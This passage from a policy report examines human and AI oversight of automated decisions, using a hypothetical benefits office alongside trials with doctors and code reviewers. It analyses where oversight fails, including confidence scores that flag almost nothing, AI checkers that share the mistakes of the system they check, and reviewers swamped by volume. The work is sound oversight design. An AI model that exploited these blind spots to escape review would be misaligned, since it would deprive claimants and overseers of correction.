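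The four conditions are a philosophical definition, and whether a reviewer meets them depends heavily on how much knowledge counts as enough. The mid-Atlantic bail judges had the authority to decide, a written report on each defendant and, presumably, good intentions, yet most of them did worse than the tool. They may have lacked sufficient knowledge, but the main evidence for that is their poor results. The office can therefore use the checks to identify a review that has no chance of working, but it has to measure how many errors a review catches to find out whether it does work.

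### Judging the file before seeing the score

The office can hide the score until the caseworker has reached a view, so that it doesn't shape her first impression. She reads the file, records whether she would pay or refuse, and gives a reason. She then sees the score and may change her mind. The office keeps both answers. The EDPS suggests asking for a decision before showing the score where the work isn't urgent.

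The two answers also help an auditor. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence, and an external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. A record of the officers' first judgements would help show how much of that agreement was deference. Suppose the benefits office finds that its caseworkers changed 40 of 200 decisions after seeing the score, correcting a mistake in 12 and introducing one in 28. It should then withhold the score from them, as DWP does.

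*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which force people to think before they accept an AI's suggestion. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates without changing the flavour much. A simulated AI made suggestions, 75% of which were right. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others faced an obstacle, such as having to wait for the suggestion or make their own choice first.

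| Share who found the main source of carbohydrates | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the prompts recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing its suggestion. Participants followed the wrong suggestion 48% of the time with the prompts and 64% without them. But accuracy across all the meals hardly changed. Judging from the averages, people with the prompts did slightly worse when the AI was right, at about 67% compared with 72% without them. The prompts therefore make most sense where accepting a bad suggestion does more harm than rejecting a good one.

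Participants also rated the system as more complex with the prompts (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64 without them). They trusted it slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it, though chance could explain both differences. Participants who trusted and liked the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so if managers let staff choose their favourite design, staff may pick the one with which they miss the most errors.

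If recording a first judgement takes a minute, the office needs about ten extra hours a month for its 585 flagged files. That is little compared with the 244 hours that proper checks take, but a caseworker with three minutes per file would spend a third of that time on it.

The participants were members of the public judging meals online, so the benefit for caseworkers might be larger or smaller. When participants also had to choose the best replacement, a harder task, the prompts clearly helped only those who said they enjoy demanding thinking.

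### Sending uncertain cases to people

An office that can't afford to have someone read every file may send caseworkers only the cases with low confidence scores. The software scores each output, and the office sets the threshold below which a case goes to a caseworker.

Sterz and colleagues describe a more refined version called conformal prediction. The software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has one answer, the software acts on it. If it has several, a person chooses among them, and for some tasks this has produced more accurate decisions. The method is less useful to a caseworker who can only pay or refuse, because a set containing both answers shows only that the software could not rule out either one.

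How well a confidence score selects outputs for human review depends on what the score measures. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used the language model GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, and compared the results with human coders' labels. She set the model up in eight ways and, for each, flagged every output with a confidence score below 0.99 for human review. The share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, although all eight setups were about equally accurate.

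| Setup | Flagged for review | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on questions not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 36.0% | 69.6% | 83.6% |
| Model reasons before answering | 0.9% | 68.5% | 68.7% |

In the default setup, the rule was useful because it flagged about two-thirds of the errors. The other third, roughly 126 wrong labels, would have passed without review. When the model reasoned first, its scores were close to 1 for almost everything, right or wrong, and about 98% of the errors would have passed without review.

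Part of the problem may come from how Yorke extracted the scores. When the model reasoned before answering, the score could come from a point before the final answer, so it may not have measured confidence in that answer. The study also had no reviewers, and some of the human labels may be wrong. But an office could easily buy software with the same weakness and never notice, since accuracy would look normal.

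An office also cannot solve this by running the software several times and sending reviewers only the cases where the answers differ, because versions of one model can share a mistake. On 191 questions, all eight setups gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one.

No threshold will catch a case that the software gets wrong with high confidence, such as the claimant whose brother was repaying a loan. The office therefore also has to review a random sample of the cases it would otherwise not review. Suppose its software decides 8,000 claims a month with high confidence and gets 2% of them wrong. Referring only low-confidence claims to staff would miss all 160 errors. If staff thoroughly check a random 400 of the 8,000, they should find about eight errors, which would put the error rate between 1% and 4%. Even if they found none, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75%,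 or 60 wrong decisions a month.

If several of the eight have the same cause, the office can search the other 7,600 claims for it, as it could after a run of successful appeals. The EDPS recommends using reviewers' findings in system updates and training. It also recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high and including different groups of people in the sample.

### Adding a second reader

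An office can use a second reader in two ways. In a sequential review, one caseworker decides and a colleague confirms or challenges the decision. In a parallel review, both judge the file without knowing the other's view. The EDPS associates sequential review with accountability and reflection, and parallel review with independent judgement, but gives no figure for how many more errors either one catches.

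The benefit of a second reader depends on whether the two readers miss the same errors. If each catches 40% and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 64%. But suppose the file contains no trace of half the errors, and each reader independently catches 80% of the rest. Each still catches 40% overall, but together they catch only 48%, because neither can detect the errors that left no trace. In that case, asking the claimant for an explanation would do more good than hiring another reader.

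Two readers may also each leave the hard work to the other. Gaube and colleagues found this risk in a hiring system with two designated overseers, using a template they had created for documenting who oversees what. The office should state what each reader must check and what happens if they disagree. It could pay the claim, for example, unless both readers find evidence of fraud.

Reading all 585 flagged files twice would take about 488 hours a month. Reserving the second reading for the highest-risk cases, as in the Swedish breast-screening trial, would take less time.

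### Protecting time and giving feedback

To set aside enough protected time for review, the office times some thorough checks, multiplies the average by the number of flags, and schedules that many hours. If it can provide only 122 hours instead of 244, it should raise its threshold until the software flags about 290 claims, rather than halve the time for each. It will miss some fraud that way, but it won't refuse people whose files nobody has properly read.

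Reviewers may also need breaks. The EU allows airport staff to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* points out that little is known about how their performance changes over time. A newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which screeners with a heavy workload began to miss more after ten minutes. Their detection rate fell by 2% and then declined faster. Reading bank statements is different work, so the office can't copy the 20-minute limit, but it can test whether its own caseworkers miss more late in a shift.

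Feedback is harder to arrange, but the office can tell each caseworker what colleagues found when they re-examined a random sample of her decisions, including refusals. The EDPS also wants deployers to collect reports from the people affected, through feedback forms, appeals and anonymous complaints, and pass what they learn to reviewers. There is still little evidence that feedback helps.

Training can give reviewers some of the same experience in advance. The EDPS recommends showing them real examples of the system's failures and telling them which kind of error does more harm. It cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias.

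### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure a review is to put cases with known answers in the queue. A small team writes files for fictional claimants who are honest but whom the software might plausibly flag, gives the files high scores, and mixes them with real ones. After a caseworker decides on one, she sees on the screen that it was a test and whether she was right. Staff should know that some files are tests, but not which ones.

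Airports do this with threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray images of, typically, 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the American rule that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

Suppose the benefits office plants 50 wrongly flagged claims over three months, about 3% of the flagged files, and its caseworkers clear 20 of them. The catch rate is 20/50, or 40%. With only 50 tests, chance could have moved that figure quite a lot. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the catch rate and n the number of tests. Here it gives 40% plus or minus 13.6 points, or roughly 26% to 54%.

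If the same rate applies to the 495 honest people whom the software flags each month, the caseworkers clear about 198 of them and refuse 297. Even at the top of the interval, about 230 honest people would lose their payments every month. The office therefore doesn't need a bigger test before it acts. It should either pause refusals that rest on this review or send them to a second reader, and it should stop telling the public that its staff catch the software's mistakes.

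Next, the office should find out why the caseworkers missed the other 30 mistakes. If they never opened the bank statements, the office should change the layout or the quota. If they read the statements and misunderstood them, they need training. If they saw the mistake and refused the claim anyway, somebody should look at what happens to staff who override the score. The office can then make the change and retest with new files. A rise from 40% to 60% on another 50 tests would be encouraging, but the true improvement could be anything from 1 to 39 percentage points. With 200 tests in a round, the margin of error for a 40% catch rate shrinks to about 7 points.

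The office should not use the 50 tests to rank its staff. If five caseworkers each got ten tests, and one caught two while another caught six, the difference could easily be luck. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining data until the sample is large enough, and using a large, representative set of test items.

A catch rate also means little without a false alarm rate, because a caseworker who cleared every claim would catch all 50 planted errors. The team should therefore also plant some fraudulent claims that the software flagged correctly. If caseworkers wrongly cleared 10 out of 50 such claims, then at that rate they would let through about 18 of the 90 frauds flagged each month while clearing 198 honest people.

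Planted errors have to look real, or reviewers will learn to spot the tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had screeners rate a sample of the test images that airports use. The screeners found visible flaws in 24% of the images and unrealistic scenarios in 26%, and 34% had at least one of these problems.

Real errors may also be harder to catch than invented ones, especially if the same things mislead both the reviewer and the software. To measure this, Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security, proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the system's own errors by its miss rate on errors planted independently. The benefits office's caseworkers missed 60% of the planted errors. Suppose a thorough re-examination of real files shows that they missed 45 of 50 real errors, or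 90%. The ratio is then 1.5, and the caseworkers catch 10% of real errors, not the 40% they caught in the planted test. The office needs the random sample as well as the planted errors to calculate this ratio.

Planting errors may make reviewers more alert, because it gives them more to find and immediate feedback. Riz à Porta and colleagues base this argument on research on motivation, which is indirect evidence. In the invented office, 85% of flags are already wrong, so the main value of planting errors is that somebody knows the right answer in the planted cases.

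### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that better job design can fix human oversight. Of the 41 policies he surveyed from around the world, 20 restrict decisions made by software alone, and the others require officials to keep their discretion or require their oversight to be "meaningful".

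Green argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by giving a person a nominal role. Officials with real discretion usually override software in ways that make decisions worse. Policies on meaningful oversight also say that reviewers should understand the software and not depend on it. But explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified the underlying problem in 1983, which is that organisations install a machine because it does a job better than a person, then ask the person to check that the machine is doing it well.

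Green also argues that these policies make flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score can't improve sentencing unless it changes some sentences.

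Oversight policies also shift blame from leaders and vendors to the people who use the system. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Green adds that even reviewers who caught every error wouldn't address the objection that police facial recognition expands surveillance, and would make the technology easier to defend.

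He therefore wants agencies to justify a system before they use it for important decisions. An agency would first have to show that the use shouldn't be banned outright. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is, judging by rigorous tests, openness about the code and data, and what is at stake. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the software is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the software is trustworthy, the software can do most of the decision-making. In cases between these two, people should decide alone unless tests show that the software improves their decisions.

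The agency also could not adopt the system without evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. Finally, it would publish its case, which the public would have to review and approve before the system went live. The EDPS also supports public evaluation and approval before deployment, in addition to human oversight.

Green's claim about reviewers now looks too broad, because the child protection workers and the Swedish radiologists both did well when they had a score but made the final decisions themselves. But these results also support his proposal, because somebody tested those arrangements instead of assuming they worked.

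The invented office could gather the basic evidence fairly cheaply. Review reduces errors if more than half of the reviewers' overrides are right, so the office could run the software on a trial basis, without letting it affect any payments, and have experts re-examine 200 overrides. If 60% were right, the 95% confidence interval would run from 53% to 67%, which would be enough to show that the reviewers reduced errors. At half an hour per file, this would take 100 hours, less than half the time a proper review of the flagged claims takes every month. Public consultation would cost more, and a small agency might struggle to find independent experts, but Green asks for this only where the stakes are high.

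A better objection is that consultation causes delay. If new software would prevent 100 wrongful refusals a month, six months of consultation would leave 600 people wrongly refused. But rushing can be much worse. Michigan's system helped to produce roughly 2,000 fraud findings a month that the state later reversed. Updates are a harder problem, because Yorke's experiment shows that changing a model's instructions can drastically alter which cases reach a reviewer while accuracy stays the same. A few such changes could leave an approval out of date, but a public vote on each one would be absurd. It would be more practical for the public to approve the purpose and the minimum catch rate, and for auditors to repeat the tests after every change.

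People who approve a system in advance also can't foresee every case. The public might reasonably agree that late declarations of earnings should count against claimants, without thinking of someone who declared late because she was in intensive care. Green doesn't want to abolish human oversight, and he would keep software away from decisions that need a lot of discretion. But an office can't always tell in advance which claims those are, because a routine claim may become exceptional only when the claimant explains what happened. And majority approval doesn't protect people whom the majority distrusts; Robodebt was the policy of an elected government.

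The office would therefore still need someone with the power to make exceptions, even after the public had approved the system. Cases like the one in intensive care may be too rare to show up in a trial of 200 overrides, so the argument for having that person depends on what the office owes the claimant, whatever the trial finds about accuracy.

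## What can a reviewer add when the system is more accurate or much faster?

The invented benefits office could stop asking caseworkers to approve every refusal and still keep someone with the power to make exceptions. It might stop because its software has become more accurate than the caseworkers, so that their changes introduce more errors than they fix, or because the software produces decisions faster than they can read them. Hiring more caseworkers would help with the volume but wouldn't make their reviews more accurate.

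### Doctors with language models

Most of the trials of professionals working with language models involve doctors. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial in which GPT-4 outscored 50 physicians. The trial took place in late 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It was also less conclusive than it sounds. The confidence interval for the benefit of giving physicians the model ran from −4 to 8 percentage points, so, as Sánchez points out, a modest benefit remains possible. GPT-4's own score came from three runs through six cases, with instructions the researchers had refined beforehand.

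Two later trials found clearer benefits. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool to Teammate*, customised GPT-4 to reason together with clinicians. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave written kidney cases to 97 clinicians, mostly kidney specialists, and showed GPT-5's suggestions to about half of the clinicians. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the clinician's top three. They also summarise the results of the earlier trials. Each trial used different cases and a different marking scheme, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

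| Trial | Model | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on the workflow | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |

In the kidney trial, clinicians lost ground to GPT-5 when they kept their own wrong answers after seeing its correct ones. They answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could change their answer. In 178 cases the clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Clinicians corrected 85 of these answers and kept their mistake in the other 93. Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a bad suggestion. The risk of automation bias from a wrong suggestion was probably higher than one in 69, because the 69 seem to include cases in which GPT-5 agreed with the clinician. If a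 hospital let GPT-5 make the diagnosis and asked these clinicians to review it, the 93 would be overrides of correct outputs.

An extended version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports an April 2026 trial with a newer model, GPT-5.4. In the trial, 101 American physicians each wrote treatment plans for six cases, some with AI and some without. Physicians did better with AI, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. Those who used GPT-5.4 sent it fewer than two messages per case on average and often left its good advice out of their plans.

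Yet the physicians also thought of things that GPT-5.4 had missed. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model. The scoring may exaggerate this gain, because it often penalised a plan for omitting a step that a doctor might consider too obvious to write down. But the result suggests, as the study of radiologists did, that when people combine their own judgement with an AI's, they lose much of the possible benefit.

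### Cases that somebody has already written up

In these trials, the doctor and the model received the same written case, after somebody had already questioned the patient and decided which answers mattered. Goh and colleagues warn that their result does not support letting a model diagnose patients without a physician's oversight, partly because clinicians had curated and summarised the cases. Wu and colleagues used cases closer to practice, based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists, and kept some of the original distractions and gaps. But they added details where a case was unclear, and nobody could look anything up in the patient's chart.

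Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, in which the models outperformed people in only a third of direct comparisons. They did so less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

A benefits claim depends even more on gathering facts, since the file may not show that deposits were a loan from the claimant's brother until someone asks about them. An AI might also ask such questions. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 patients describe their symptoms to a Google system called AMIE before an urgent care appointment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. Assessors who didn't know whether AMIE or a doctor had produced the diagnoses and treatment plans rated the two about equally, although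 the doctors' plans were more practical and cost less.

The study had no comparison group, and it excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints. The doctors could read AMIE's conversation before they saw the patient, so their diagnoses were not independent of its suggestions. The medical records that supplied the "final" diagnosis may not have been independent either. A physician watched every conversation live and never had to stop one, which is encouraging about safety, but this supervision took more human time than an ordinary review would.

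*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested an arrangement that takes less physician time, in which the AI interviewed simulated patients and a physician reviewed its notes afterwards. The AI scored 64.2% on drawing out warning symptoms, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for two groups of clinicians. It still missed some symptoms, and a reviewer who reads only the notes may not notice that the AI never asked about them.

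There is much less evidence about caseworkers. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) mentions a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbot was accurate. Judging a whole claim is a much broader task, and the trial doesn't show that software does it better than caseworkers.

### Twice as much to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. By April 2026, each developer was submitting about twice as many pull requests as before, and the whole company 3.1 times as many. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load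 on each reviewer doubled.

The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on in writing fell from 39% to 21%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume roughly shows what happened for every 100 changes the company used to handle.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 100 | 310 |
| Human reviewer left a comment | 39 | 65 |
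| Human approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers therefore commented on more changes than before, but the number that no human reviewed grew ninefold. Meanwhile, the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

These figures don't prove that the reviews got worse, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to add. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues say that such measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. If quality did hold up, the AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the human reviews may never have caught much. The data don't show which. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI, and it could undo a bad change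 more easily than a claimant can recover from missing a rent payment.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. A human other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI. For changes that did show one, the share was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared after adjusting for who had contributed the changes, so AI may not have caused it. But among developers who ran fleets of AI agents, the share of changes reviewed by another human fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

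### Sixty-three seconds each

Suppose a benefits agency's software produces 2,000 decisions a day, and five reviewers each have seven hours to check them. That leaves 63 seconds per decision. If a proper check takes 10 minutes, the five reviewers can check 210 decisions a day, and the agency would need 48 reviewers to check all 2,000.

Suppose also that 40 of the 2,000 decisions (2%) are wrong, and that a reviewer catches 10% of errors with a 63-second look and 80% with a proper check.

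| How the reviewers spend the day | Decisions checked | Errors among them | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quick look at everything | 2,000 | 40 | 4 |
| A proper check of 210 chosen at random | 210 | 4 | 3 |
| A proper check of the 210 riskiest, if they contain half the errors | 210 | 20 | 16 |

The quick look seems slightly better than the random sample only if we ignore the correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn. If hurried reviewers overturn just 1% of correct decisions, they add about 20 mistakes while removing 4.

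Choosing the riskiest decisions for review works only if the software can identify them. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems that audit medical records. Two were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. At the agency, that would mean 784 or 592 checks a day, far more than its reviewers could manage.

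### Ending approval case by case

If software decides better alone than with a reviewer, every approval requirement harms the people whose correct decisions the reviewer overturns. Arguments about human oversight never name these people, but they lose just as much as those whom the software misjudges. Where reviewers have 63 seconds, approval may add nothing except a person to blame. Wu and colleagues consider case-by-case oversight of large volumes of medical advice "neither scalable nor cognitively sustainable", and expect clinicians to move towards auditing AI systems instead.

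The trials with doctors don't yet justify this step for any particular agency or hospital. An agency would need to compare its software with its own reviewers on its own cases, including cases with incomplete files. It would also need to repeat the comparison as claims and software change, and in the EU it would need an exception to Article 22.

The head of the agency can answer for the system without signing every letter, so the more serious obstacle is the right to a hearing. A claimant whose reviewer spends 63 seconds on her file isn't getting a hearing now, so she loses little if that review ends. But she should still be able to explain herself before losing her income, especially if the agency is accusing her of fraud. Huq's alternative, a well-calibrated system, gives her no way to do that.

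The invented benefits office could meet this objection without reading all 585 flagged files. It could send each claimant the reason for the flag, keep paying while it waited, and have a caseworker study every reply. If 30% of claimants replied, checking their files properly would take about 73 hours a month, instead of 244 for all the files. The office should try another way of reaching the other 70% before refusing anyone for not replying, to avoid repeating Robodebt's treatment of people who didn't respond.

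### Keeping approval where mistakes are grave

A system can be more accurate than a doctor on average and still occasionally make a disastrous mistake that the doctor would have caught. Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four specialised medical tools, and found that they gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. An appeal can't undo an irreversible mistake, which is a good reason to have a person check the decision before it takes effect. Even if reviewers introduce many minor errors when they override the system, preventing one death can outweigh them.

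However, reviewers won't necessarily catch an error just because it is severe. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an essential test. A doctor who checks the recommendations one by one may approve them all without noticing that something essential is missing. She would be more likely to notice if she wrote her own plan before seeing the model's.

Waiting can also cause harm. In 37% of the cases, doing nothing had the potential for severe harm, which was worse than any model's advice. It therefore makes sense to require approval before a harmful or irreversible step but let urgent help go ahead without approval. A benefits agency, for example, would let the software make payments on its own but require a person to approve any refusal.

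This position also fits the due process argument better than ending approval does, because people get a hearing before they lose anything. But whether it is practical depends on the number of refusals. The agency's five reviewers can properly examine up to 210 a day. If 600 of its 2,000 daily decisions are refusals, the agency must hire more people or refuse claims more slowly.

### Moving people to samples, exceptions and appeals

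The agency could instead divide its 210 proper daily checks into 60 decisions chosen at random, 90 difficult ones that the software or staff refer, and 60 appeals. In a month of 22 working days, the random checks would cover 1,320 decisions. If the true error rate was 2% and the checks found every error, the agency could estimate the rate to within about 0.8 percentage points. It could also notice when an update made the software worse.

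This gives the agency the most information for its money, and people who appeal get ten minutes of a reviewer's attention. Most other people who receive a wrong decision get no review. That may be tolerable when a payment arrives two days late, but when a family is about to lose its only income, a later appeal is a poor substitute for a hearing beforehand.

Managers can also cut the sample whenever staff are busy, and nobody outside would know. He and his colleagues advise software companies to set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review. A benefits agency could publish the same kinds of targets.

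### Letting other AI systems help

An AI assistant can save reviewers time by pointing out what to check. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated checks on decisions about SNAP, the American programme that helps poor households buy food. Some states already use risk scores to choose which files an experienced colleague should double-check. The simulation added a language model that compares the documents with the caseworker's entries and flags specific discrepancies. Checking files by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as using the flags and scores together.

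Nobody has tested the language model on real SNAP cases, so the result depends on assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that a reviewer takes 5 minutes to check a flag, that 80% of flags are real errors, and that she corrects 80% of those, which gives about 7.7 corrections an hour. Without flags, she was assumed to take 10 minutes to check one part of a file and to correct an error there half the time, so she would correct only three errors an hour even if every part she checked had one. Flags kept their advantage under a wide range of other assumptions. But the model can't flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned, because the documents contain no trace of it.

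*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of software developers in which 79% had used AI to understand the changes they were reviewing or to guide their review. Using AI also creates work, since 89% said they check whether its comments are valid.

The main danger is that the assistant makes the same mistakes as the system it is checking. Suppose the agency adds a second AI as an assistant, and it catches 80% of the first one's 40 daily errors and wrongly questions 5% of its correct decisions. Reviewers would get 130 flags a day, which they could check in about 11 hours at 5 minutes each, and the assistant would miss only 8 errors. But if it makes the same mistake as the first system in half of the 40 cases and catches 80% of the rest, it catches 16 errors and misses 24. The agency would then see 114 flags instead of 130, and might take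 the drop as a good sign.

Using models from different companies may reduce this risk. When Wu and colleagues had AI systems review medical advice, a model did on average 2.6 percentage points better reviewing another company's work than its own. The strength of the final reviewer mattered more, and some combinations did no better than the best model alone.

A person still has to be accountable for what the two systems do together. A second AI could help that person a great deal in an ordinary case, for example by finding the words "loan repayment" on page 14 of a file within seconds. But if a claimant declared her earnings late because she was in intensive care, the reason might not be in the file, and a caseworker would have to use the time saved to call her.
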